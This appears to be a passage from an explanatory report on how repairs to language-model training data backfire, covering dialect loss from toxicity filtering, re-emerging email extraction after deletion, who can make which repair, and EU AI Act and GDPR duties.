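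The two results are compatible if filtering works better for withholding knowledge than for teaching a behavior such as refusal. *Deep Ignorance* kept models from acquiring knowledge, which they could then learn only from new data. But a model that has never seen harmful text may not recognize which requests to refuse. By analogy, filtering a patient's diagnosis out of the training data should protect it durably, but filtering should be less dependable against bias, because a model may need to recognize a stereotype to avoid it. The experiments didn't test either case.

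### Repairs that cause another failure

A toxicity filter can remove the speech of minorities along with offensive text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, found this in C4, a web collection whose makers had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. This removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in white-aligned English. A word list ignores context, so it can remove a harmless conversation among friends as well as an insult.

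Standard bias tests could miss this damage. When Trhlik and colleagues removed all toxic and hateful sentences, 3.39% of their text, bias fell substantially and performance fell slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic text did contribute to bias. But their tests compare stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, so they don't measure how well a model handles a dialect that has become rarer in its data.

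Rewriting the toxic sentences with another language model avoided most deletions and slightly improved performance, but it reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model added its own biases. Developers who filter for toxicity should therefore compare deletion rates across dialects before training and test the model's comprehension of each dialect afterwards.

Protecting one person's privacy can expose someone else. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on text with email addresses and extracted as many addresses as they could with 25,000 fixed prompts. They then deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the same prompts produced others. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before no more appeared. Retraining on unchanged data produced fewer distinct addresses in all five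 trials, so chance doesn't explain the effect.

The newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the beginning. Even retraining without the deleted data didn't protect the people whose data remained. After honoring a deletion request, a developer should test whether the model leaks anyone's data.

Repairing one failure can also worsen another. In experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, private training lowered the share of supported claims, and Google's attempt to diversify Gemini's pictures produced historically inaccurate images. A repair should therefore have to pass tests for bias, privacy leakage and hallucination, not only for the failure it targets.

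### Who has the data and the weights

Dataset makers can repair the most models at once. Hong and colleagues compare a dataset to a root and the models trained on it to leaves. When they wrote, the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, had been downloaded 2.2 million times. CommonPool's makers intended it for academic research, but its license also allows commercial use, so they have little control over where its faults end up. Before releasing a dataset, its makers can remove personal documents, publish counts by group and language, and record what each filter discarded.

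Model developers have both the data and the weights, so only they can pretrain with privacy protections, rebalance the pretraining mixture or compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. They can also see which repair caused which side effect if they keep intermediate versions.

A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has the weights, or limited access through a service, but not the pretraining data. It can clean its own records, limit how much the model forgets and repeat the safety tests. It can't check whether its customers' details were already in the model's training data unless the developer cooperates. A deployer that only rents a model has neither the training data nor the weights, but it alone controls what enters each prompt, what the product remembers and when it withholds an answer.

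No single party can make every repair, because a deployer can't fix a biased dataset and a dataset maker can't stop a product from putting a diagnosis in an email. When a company buys a model, the contract should therefore state who tests for each failure and who pays for a repair.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and puts most duties on their providers, the companies that release them in the EU under their own names. Since August 2, 2025, the provider of a new model has had to document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the summary.

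In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for these summaries, in which providers name the large public datasets they used. For pages they collected themselves, they list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Such a summary would show that a model had trained on CommonPool, but the job seeker couldn't use it to find out that their résumé was in the dataset.

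Someone who only publishes a dataset isn't a provider under these rules. The maker of a contrastive model such as CLIP probably isn't one either. The Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

A firm that modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the guidelines, this happens if

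C_modification > C_original / 3,

where C is the number of computing operations used in training. If the firm doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the data it added.

Few firms will reach the one-third threshold. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model that was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Training every weight takes about the same computing power per token in both stages, so the hospital would have to use more than 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Ten passes over 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each come to 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of that. Yet those ten passes could store patients' details in the model and weaken its safety training, and the one-third rule would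 miss these risks because it measures only the scale of a change.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model can file complaints against its provider. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concern a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses such as hiring.

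For most general-purpose models, the duties concern documentation and copyright. They set no limit on how often a model may hallucinate, leak personal data or favor one group. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce such risks, and those rules focus on large-scale harm.

### When the training data was unlawful

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has no computing threshold and applies to the hospital as well as the original developer. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The opinion addresses, among other questions, what happens to later users if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully.

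If the model still contains personal data and the same company goes on to use it, the authority decides case by case whether the original violation also makes the later use unlawful. If another company deploys the model, that company should first assess whether the developer broke the law, considering where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. The greater the risk to the people concerned, the more thorough the assessment should be.

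If the model is anonymous, the earlier violation doesn't affect its later use. The GDPR then applies only to new personal data, such as what customers type into the product. The Board's strict standard for anonymity requires that the chance of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set, or obtaining it through queries, even unintentionally, be insignificant. Authorities have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

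A model that has stopped outputting addresses would probably not meet this standard if brief fine-tuning makes it output them again. A developer has a much stronger case if it removed personal data before training or trained with differential privacy at a small ε. A deployer should ask for the results of extraction tests, including tests run after further fine-tuning, rather than accept a general assurance that the model is anonymous.

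Authorities can fine a developer, restrict the use of a model, or order the deletion of unlawfully used data. If these measures aren't enough, they can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. Such an order wouldn't by itself delete copies that other companies had already downloaded.
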